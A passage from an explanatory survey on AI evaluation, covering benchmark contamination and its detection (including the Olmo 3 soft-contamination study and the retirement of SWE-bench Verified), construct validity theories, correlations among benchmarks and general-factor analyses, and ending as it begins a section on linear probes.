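- It may have trained on a semantic duplicate, which poses the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found one for this task in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. It has a different function name and uses a different method, but it also flattens a nested list.
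- It may have read a published solution or a discussion that gives away part of the answer without stating the task.
- It may have practised on thousands of other short Python exercises, none of them equivalent to this one.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that test material also spreads through other models' writing, which may contain reworded test items or parts of solutions.

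If the training data contains an exact copy of a test item, the model can recall the answer. If it contains a semantic duplicate, which is the same problem in different wording, the model has seen everything it needs to solve the item but still has to recognise the problem. Training on other exercises can help only by teaching the model something that also works on tasks it has not seen.

### Searching the training data

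Developers who have the training data can cut each test item into short, overlapping runs of words, search the data for each run and flag the items that match. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Developers can delete the matching text before training, or compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items afterwards. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's developers estimated, by comparing scores, that overlap might have added up to 8 percentage points to Llama 3's score on one common-sense benchmark and 14 on another. Such an estimate assumes that the flagged items are no easier than the rest.

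A search for 13-word runs that appear in both the test and the training data can miss paraphrases. It can also produce false positives. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so they match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the test's questions never appeared there.

### Looking for traces in the model

Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can sometimes see how probable a model finds a piece of text. Training raises the probability of the text that the model trains on, so an unusually high probability is a sign of exposure. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, calculated it for each test item as

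(sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)) ÷ (number of characters).

Dividing by the number of characters makes long and short items comparable. A high value can also mean that the text is plain and predictable, so testers often compare it with another model's value or with the value for a reworded version of the item.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the problem of predictable text by comparing the same items in different orders. Their method suits benchmarks in which the order of the items means nothing:

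1. Join the items in their published order and record the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items, record the probability again, and repeat this *m* times.
3. Count the shuffled orders that the model finds more probable than the published one.
4. Calculate (count + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1).

If a model has never seen the file, the probability it assigns to the published order is equally likely to rank first, last or anywhere between when compared with the shuffles. Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. The count of shuffles ranked above the published order is 0, and the result is 1/100, because chance alone would put the published order first 1 time in 100. If three shuffles had ranked above it, the result would be 4/100.

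Someone who tested 100 models that had never seen the benchmark would expect about one result of 1/100, so such a result does not mean there is a 99% probability that the model has seen it. With 99 shuffles, the result can never be lower than 1/100, however much more probability the model assigns to the published order than to the shuffled ones.

Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which divides the benchmark into about 50 sections. In each section, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then tests whether the average difference across sections is above zero. A small preference for the published order that recurs across many sections can give much stronger evidence than 99 shuffles of the whole file. To check the method, they planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. The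 method detected every set that appeared ten or more times, and in further trials it became reliable at about four copies. It could not reliably detect a single copy.

Oren and colleagues applied the method to several open models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of copying. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They consider this result borderline because they made so many comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) tested multilingual benchmarks and reports signs of copying in every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. Grouping related questions together in a benchmark can cause false positives, because that order may be easier for any model to predict. But the instruction-tuned version of Gemma showed signs of copying on the same benchmarks, which suggests that the order alone was not responsible.

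The order test needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also detects only word-for-word copies, so a model that passes it may still have been trained on paraphrases, solutions or similar tasks.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues call contamination "soft" when it consists of semantic duplicates. They looked for it in Olmo 3 because Olmo's developers publish their training data. They examined a random 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a model to convert each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets. They then used a language model to check whether each match posed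 the same task, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the key idea for solving it.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a sample that people had labelled. With 500 candidates per problem, that rate could produce more than 20 false matches for each, so a stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge had accepted. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the close matches sampled for MBPP were duplicates. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and they did not search most of the early training text, so the true number of duplicates may be higher.

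The MBPP figure is less surprising than it sounds, because almost any large collection of Python code would contain most of MBPP's tasks in some form. Flattening a list, for example, is a standard exercise for people learning Python.

Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that the Olmo team used for reinforcement learning. The team has since corrected this.

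Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by dividing each benchmark in half and training Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a related area. The control for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. The control for MBPP, a set of Python tasks, was HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, and the control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions.

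| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Score before (%) | Duplicated half after (%) | Other half after (%) | Control before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic (least similar type) | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic (paraphrases) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
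| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR problems raised its score by up to 22 points, and the half without duplicates gained as much as the other half. Olmo 3 could not have improved on the half without duplicates by remembering answers, so it must have learned something that works on MuSR problems in general. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings made little difference. The researchers call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR gain seems to fit this description because the control score stayed flat.

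However, the flat score on TrueDetective, the control, is weak evidence. Guessing scores about 24% on it, and Olmo 3 scored only 28.3% before the extra training. Its reasoning could have improved a lot and still been too poor for such difficult puzzles. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from training on a stronger model's worked solutions, which might help with easier detective stories too.

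Training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised the score on that half by 16.6 points but on the other half by only 2.4, as one would expect if the model mainly remembered answers. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on both halves by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval by 11.7, so the model learned something about writing short Python programs that was useful beyond MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested an amount of duplication closer to what they had found in real training data. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse late in training. They also based the amount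 of duplication on MBPP, whose simple tasks recur all over the internet, whereas their search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that a modest amount of duplication can raise scores, but not that contamination has raised published MuSR scores by this much.

### Detection in reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning can benefit from test items without memorising any particular answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained one model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. The clean model averaged 42.5% on the benchmarks and the contaminated model averaged 53.3%. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so contamination produced much of the gain that came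 from using far more clean data. On two of the six benchmarks, the contaminated model outscored the model trained on 1.2 million examples.

The researchers then tested ten detection methods on models that had trained on only half of each benchmark. They measured how often a method gave a higher suspicion score to a question from the trained half than to one from the other half, so guessing would score 50%. The best method, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, scored 89.1%. After the models were briefly trained with reinforcement learning on clean problems, its score fell to 80.1%. The score of a method that uses only the model's probabilities fell from 75.5% to 61.3%, and came close to 50% after more reinforcement learning.

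Wang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the probability of an output. Without clipping, the probability method lost 2.2 points instead of 14.2. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, it averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had the same further training. This narrowed the gap from 8.8 points to 5.1.

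Detection was even harder when the researchers took models that could already reason and trained them on test items as the final step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most of the methods did little better than guessing. The model's confidence had risen by similar amounts on questions it had seen and questions it had not. Methods that rely on a difference between the two groups cannot work if training affects both equally. The similar rise also suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers, since a list would have helped only with the questions it had seen.

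Song and colleagues look for contamination in a model's answers instead of its probabilities. They have copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add irrelevant details, then have another copy answer the results. If the model does better with the damaged versions than with the unaltered question, they suspect that the fragments are triggering memories of the benchmark. They observed this in several models. But the model sometimes received several damaged versions and only one unaltered one, so extra processing may have helped it. Some of the gains could also be chance, since there were only 100 questions.

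### When exposure fades

A test item in the training data does not necessarily raise the final score. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch and inserted benchmark questions into the training data a set number of times. They measured the amount of training text against a standard of about 20 tokens per model weight. A model with 124 million weights, trained on twice the standard amount, scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on questions it had never seen. When trained on 15 times the standard amount, it had no measurable advantage on the repeated questions. In another experiment, further training on five times the standard amount of clean text removed the effect of 144 repetitions.

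They then showed benchmark questions four times to OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion weights. Its scores on those questions rose by 17 points on average. After the model completed 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

These results seem to conflict with the lasting gains that Wang and colleagues found, but the training was different. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during the long first stage, with a great deal of new text still to come. Wang and colleagues added worked solutions near the end, with much less training afterwards. An old copy of a test on a web page may therefore matter less than a small set of practice problems used in the last stage. The effect also depends on model size. When models were trained on the same amount of text, four exposures gave one with 124 million weights an advantage of 5 points and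 one with 1.6 billion weights an advantage of 20. Much larger models also train on far more text, so neither figure applies directly to them.

### A fresh copy of an old test

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of exposure to test problems without examining any training data. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school arithmetic problems that imitate the widely used GSM8K, and compared models' scores on the two sets. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers in GSM8K.

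This comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from the old set and 4.4 from the new one. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. The new problems do not seem harder, and may be slightly easier.

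Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Either their developers had filtered the training data better, or the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because the largest Mistral model showed no drop while the smaller ones did, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for only one of its models.

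Even models whose scores dropped sharply could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. Its GSM8k score overstated its ability but was not mainly the result of memorization.

Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model had a large drop despite assigning the problems fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probability but had almost no drop, even though Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest other causes for the drops, such as training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K. Choosing this way can overfit to the test even if the model never trained on the test problems.

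### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Exposure had more serious consequences for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The projects' original fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

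OpenAI had one model question three others about the problems to draw out details they could know only from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in a project's code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem's description and fix from little more than its ID number. These examples prove that the models had seen particular problems in training, but not how much each model's score depended on it.

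OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and they judged that 59.4% had serious faults. For example, some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution using another name would fail. A model could pass such a test by reproducing the original fix from its training data. On one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added such a setting at about that time.

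The audited problems were not a random sample, so the faults may be rarer in the other 362. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is about 82 faulty ones. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84% on all 500. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains might have come largely from remembering fixes. Epoch AI, a research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

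### What a contaminated pass still shows

Contamination can help a system pass a test even if it lacks the capacity being tested, so a pass is weaker evidence of that capacity. But a pass is still no reason to think the capacity less likely than before the test. If a student has seen an exam paper in advance, her mark is weak evidence of what she knows, but she may still know the subject well. To show that a system lacks the capacity, a tester needs further evidence, such as failure on new problems of equal difficulty. Phi-2 passed more than half of the tests that used such problems.

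Students also prepare for tests by working through old exam papers, and nobody dismisses their marks for that reason alone. People often acquire an ability through practice, and the HumanEval gains suggest that Olmo 3 did too. But employers and universities that rely on an exam assume that students have practised a limited number of problems and must use general methods for the rest. A model can practise on millions of problems, which may cover nearly every type of question examiners would think to ask.

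Whether overlap matters depends on the claim. Practice on short Python functions does not undermine the claim that a model can write them, but it makes the test much less informative about whether the model can reason about unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the view that developers need only train models on all common tasks, since users would benefit even if the models generalised poorly. Such a model could be very useful, but its scores would not show how it would handle a task that its developers had not anticipated, and understanding in the working sense requires that kind of transfer.

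### Hidden tests, new items and controls

A model cannot train on a test's exact items as long as they stay secret. But to test commercial models, researchers usually have to send the questions to the companies that run them, as happened with GSM1k, and trust those companies not to train on them. Models can also still train on similar tasks, as the ARC puzzles showed. And outsiders cannot check the quality of questions they cannot see, whereas OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes a compromise: keep the questions private, but make the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them public and subject to independent oversight.

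Newly written items reduce the risk of recall, but they take a lot of work. GSM1k's writers produced 2,108 problems to obtain 1,205 usable ones, and those were only school arithmetic. Esposito and Zhang give a simple formula for how well an item distinguishes between the best models:

φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is largest when the item's difficulty matches the models' ability, and exposure ranges from 0 to 1. An item that is too easy therefore has little value even if nobody has seen it. An item at the right level loses half its value when exposure reaches 0.5. As models improve, only experts can write items of the right difficulty, so Esposito and Zhang expect costs to rise ever faster. Their evidence about experts' pay comes from micro1, a platform for such work.

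New wording also does not guarantee a new problem. Any school arithmetic question probably has many semantic duplicates online, so GSM1k can show how much a model gained from GSM8K in particular but not how well it would handle unfamiliar kinds of mathematics. Newer benchmarks can also have other defects. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it had found much less contamination in Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after the company estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

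Control benchmarks address practice on similar tasks more directly. If training raises a model's score on one benchmark but not on another that requires the same ability, the gain is probably shallow. A flat score on the control means little, though, unless the two benchmarks are closely related and the model scores well above chance on the control. Of the three controls used with Olmo 3, only HumanEval meets both conditions, and it is the one on which the model's score improved. A control can also become contaminated, especially if developers know it will be used to judge them, so testers would need to replace it from time to time.

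Benchmark designers can make later checks easier with little effort. Oren and colleagues recommend shuffling the items before publication and saying so, which makes the order test valid. OpenAI recommends protecting files with passwords and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the file. Developers can help most by publishing their training data, which made the study of Olmo 3 possible. That study cautions against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because nobody outside the companies can run the same search on most other leading models.

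## What benchmarks measure and how far they overlap

A benchmark can be free of contamination and still measure something other than what its name suggests. For example, a set of unpublished logic puzzles might mostly test whether a model follows formatting instructions. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and some researchers now apply their theories to AI.

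### Three theories of construct validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three theories of construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the oldest in 1955. In their view, a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations among constructs and test scores. The network might predict that good reasoners also have good working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers should write down these predictions before they design a reasoning test, then check whether the scores correlate as expected and revise either the test or the network if they don't.

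Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a procedure based on their theory. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, an insurer that wanted to use a reasoning benchmark to choose a model for checking claims would have to assume that success on short puzzles predicts success on long documents. If a trial showed that this held only for claims under ten pages, the insurer could still use the score to choose a model for those claims.

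In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a stricter theory, under which a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning ability exists in the test taker and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. For a language model, researchers would need evidence that something inside it does the reasoning and affects its score.

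Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's theory for language models. It does not require researchers to show that a model contains reasoning, which would be hard at present. It also explains what "reasoning" means, whereas an argument about the use of a score starts from an assumed meaning. Researchers can also check a large network, because they can give one model hundreds of tests, which few people would agree to take. Freiesleben suggests starting with a network from human psychology, since readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway.

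Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", since scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to the construct. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. Even without such a cause, the correlations would give some justification for describing models in psychological terms. But nearly all capability benchmarks correlate positively with one another. A reasoning benchmark would probably pass a check for positive correlations whatever it measured, so passing is little evidence that it measures reasoning. The network's predictions of weak or no correlation are a harder test.

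### Two common faults

A test suffers from construct underrepresentation if it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

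A benchmark can also have the opposite fault of measuring abilities it isn't meant to test, which Freiesleben calls construct overrepresentation. GSM8K's school word problems are meant to test reasoning, but they also require reading and arithmetic. A model that reasons correctly but multiplies wrongly gets no credit. The same benchmark can have both faults, and one can raise a model's score while the other lowers it.

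### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers guard against such faults. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model removed clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

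| Feature | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8 |
| Items chosen only because they were readily available | 12.3 |
| Some items chosen for that reason | 27.0 |
| Some or all items from earlier benchmarks | 42.6 |
| Some or all items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2 |
| Evidence offered for construct validity | 53.4 |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2 |
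| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0 |

Of the benchmarks that came with a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers would dispute, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

These figures are approximate. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and gave obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones.

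Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define what the benchmark measures, including any parts it has.
- Measure only that, for instance by testing separately whether models can follow the answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limitations of any reused items.
- Check for contamination and keep some items private.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
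- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

They then apply this advice to GSM8K, praising its clear definition and newly written problems but noting that its designers did not analyse errors or keep any items private. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask people who use it to support claims about logical reasoning in general to be clearer.

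### Shared items and formats

Reusing items makes benchmarks less independent of one another. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater, all taken from an earlier collection, BIG-bench. If a model does well on both, some of its success counts twice. In Bean and colleagues' review, 7.7% of benchmarks took all their items from one other benchmark.

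Benchmarks with no items in common can still share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks because of formatting problems or because the models' scores were too close together. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly, and whether benchmarks for different concepts ranked them less similarly.

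Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. The researchers also predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, using either one ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since separate estimates added 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

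Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests in which another model graded free responses.

BBQ, a benchmark meant to detect social bias, may measure reasoning ability instead. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

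The results from Desai and colleagues show that a high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of an ability separate from knowledge. The results don't show that any particular reasoning benchmark is bad, because the team assigned many of the concept labels themselves and two good tests of different kinds of reasoning might rank models differently.

### What ten correlated tests are worth

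Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. To see how much they add, put their scores on a common scale with a variance of 1. The average of *n* independent tests has a variance of 1/*n*. If every pair correlates at *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, so the tests are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten tests that correlate at 0.8 are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding another ninety raises this only to 1.25, whereas ten tests that correlated at 0.2 would be worth 3.6.

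If a single shared ability explains all the correlations between the ten tests, their average measures it very precisely. The average accounts for about 98% of the differences between models in that ability, compared with 80% for one test. But the tests provide little information about anything they don't share, and the formula doesn't identify what they do share, which could be an ability, a format or an advantage from training.

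### A general factor across models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores with a few unobserved variables called factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 on the same factor and share nothing else, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

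Studies that have applied this or similar methods to language models include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), which also summarises two earlier studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
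| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because shared variance excludes whatever is specific to one test, but most exceed the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

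*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. It favoured a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. But some flexible structures still fitted well when questions were randomly assigned to benchmarks. A benchmark's name therefore only partly explains which questions go together.

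### Other explanations for the pattern

A general factor summarises the correlations between test scores but does not explain them. Soon after Spearman proposed the idea, Godfrey Thomson showed that scores will also correlate if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

Among language models, differences in size can also make unrelated skills correlate, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose skill in translation and skill in arithmetic are unrelated except that each correlates at 0.7 with model size. The two skills will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, across a group of models of different sizes. Human populations have no close equivalent to this range of sizes.

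Training data can also cause scores on different benchmarks to correlate. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A model with more or better data, or with more of the test items in its data, may improve on all of them at once. Later models also tend to beat earlier ones on every test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

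Krakauer also removed the general component itself. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But an average of about −0.25 is almost inevitable when five tests contribute almost equally to a component, because what remains after removing it must roughly cancel out. The individual pairs are more informative. Results on hard mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, which may reflect a separate reasoning ability, though the evidence is tentative because it comes from only 19 models.

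### Separating size from capability

Kearns, who also worked on Bean and colleagues' review, tried to separate model size from capability using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that closed to new entries in March 2025. The data cover 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Kearns's model has two layers:

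- capability = (effect of size × logarithm of the number of weights) + remainder
- task score = (loadings × capabilities) + error peculiar to the task

An ordinary factor model has only the second layer, so it has no way to represent size except as a capability. Kearns also allowed for the fact that scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve, from the level of guessing towards 100%. Apart from constants for each task's difficulty and steepness, this means replacing each score with

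log((score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − score)).

An ordinary factor model of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's full model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

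The results support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, almost the same shares as when size was included. So the curve, not the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. And the new factors can correlate with one another, so dividing the variance among them does not show that the models lack general ability.

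In a simpler calculation, Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula for correlated tests, the 19 tasks were worth about 1.5 independent tests before the adjustment and 2.0 after it. Some of the remaining overlap could come from differences in training data, which the number of weights doesn't capture.

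Including size improved a standard measure of how well a model fits for its complexity. Kearns's model also predicted results on 12 of the 19 left-out tasks better than a rival method did, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Hardy and colleagues interpret the link with size differently, concluding that larger models have more general capability. After they controlled for who submitted each model and how its developers had trained it further, the general factor still rose steadily with size. Of the factors specific to one benchmark, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose much.

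The two interpretations are partly compatible. Older children know more words and can do harder sums than younger ones, so vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate across a school. The correlation comes from age, which is not itself an ability, but the older children really are better at both. Similarly, that size raises all of a model's scores is no reason to think the scores are misleading. It does weaken the case for a single mechanism behind them, since size could improve many separate mechanisms at once.

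Both studies of the leaderboard cover thousands of models, but Hardy and colleagues note that many entries are modified copies of a few original models, so the studies provide less evidence than they would if the models had been developed separately. The leaderboard also contains no closed commercial models, and today's best models could show a different pattern.

### What agreement adds to a claim of understanding

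Correlations between benchmarks describe differences among models, not how well any one model does. A model that scores 95% on tests of law, chemistry and programming can answer all three kinds of question, even if models always rank in the same order on the three tests. When many benchmarks rank models alike, a model that leads on nine will probably do well on a similar tenth that it hasn't taken. This supports inferring a general capacity from a score, but only for tasks like those already tested. For example, some models that did well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles did badly on ARC-AGI-3's games.

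When tests agree, the strength of their support for a claim of understanding depends on why they agree. In the earlier made-up example, passing one demanding test raised the probability of a capacity from 0.3 to 0.79. Passing a second, equally demanding test would raise it to 0.97 if the two tests had unrelated flaws. If every system that passed the first test was certain to pass the second, the probability would stay at 0.79. Scores could be strongly correlated in both cases, so the size of the correlation is not enough to tell them apart.

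Researchers can learn more by varying the method. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs, each with several methods, and Desai and colleagues adapted the idea. To test whether a model understands pumps, researchers could ask multiple-choice questions, have it predict what happens when a valve sticks, and let it repair a simulated pump. They could then test its understanding of contract law in the same three formats. If results on pumps agreed more closely across formats than with results on law in the same format, the format would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

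According to Cronbach and Meehl's theory, high scores with this pattern would be good evidence that a model understands pumps in the working sense. Borsboom's theory would also require evidence that something in the model amounts to an understanding of pumps and causes its correct answers.

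## Evidence from inside the models

The evidence that Borsboom's theory requires has to come from inside a system, because different internal processes can produce the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on the same sums and found that minor changes to the set-up led them to learn different methods of addition. Some networks learned several methods at once. If two such networks answer every question correctly, they get the same test score even though they add differently.

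### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that researchers train to predict some fact about the input from that list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

w · x + b,

where x is the activity and the probe learns w and b. It multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Researchers could train one on sentences that mention a bridge and sentences that don't, then test it on new sentences.

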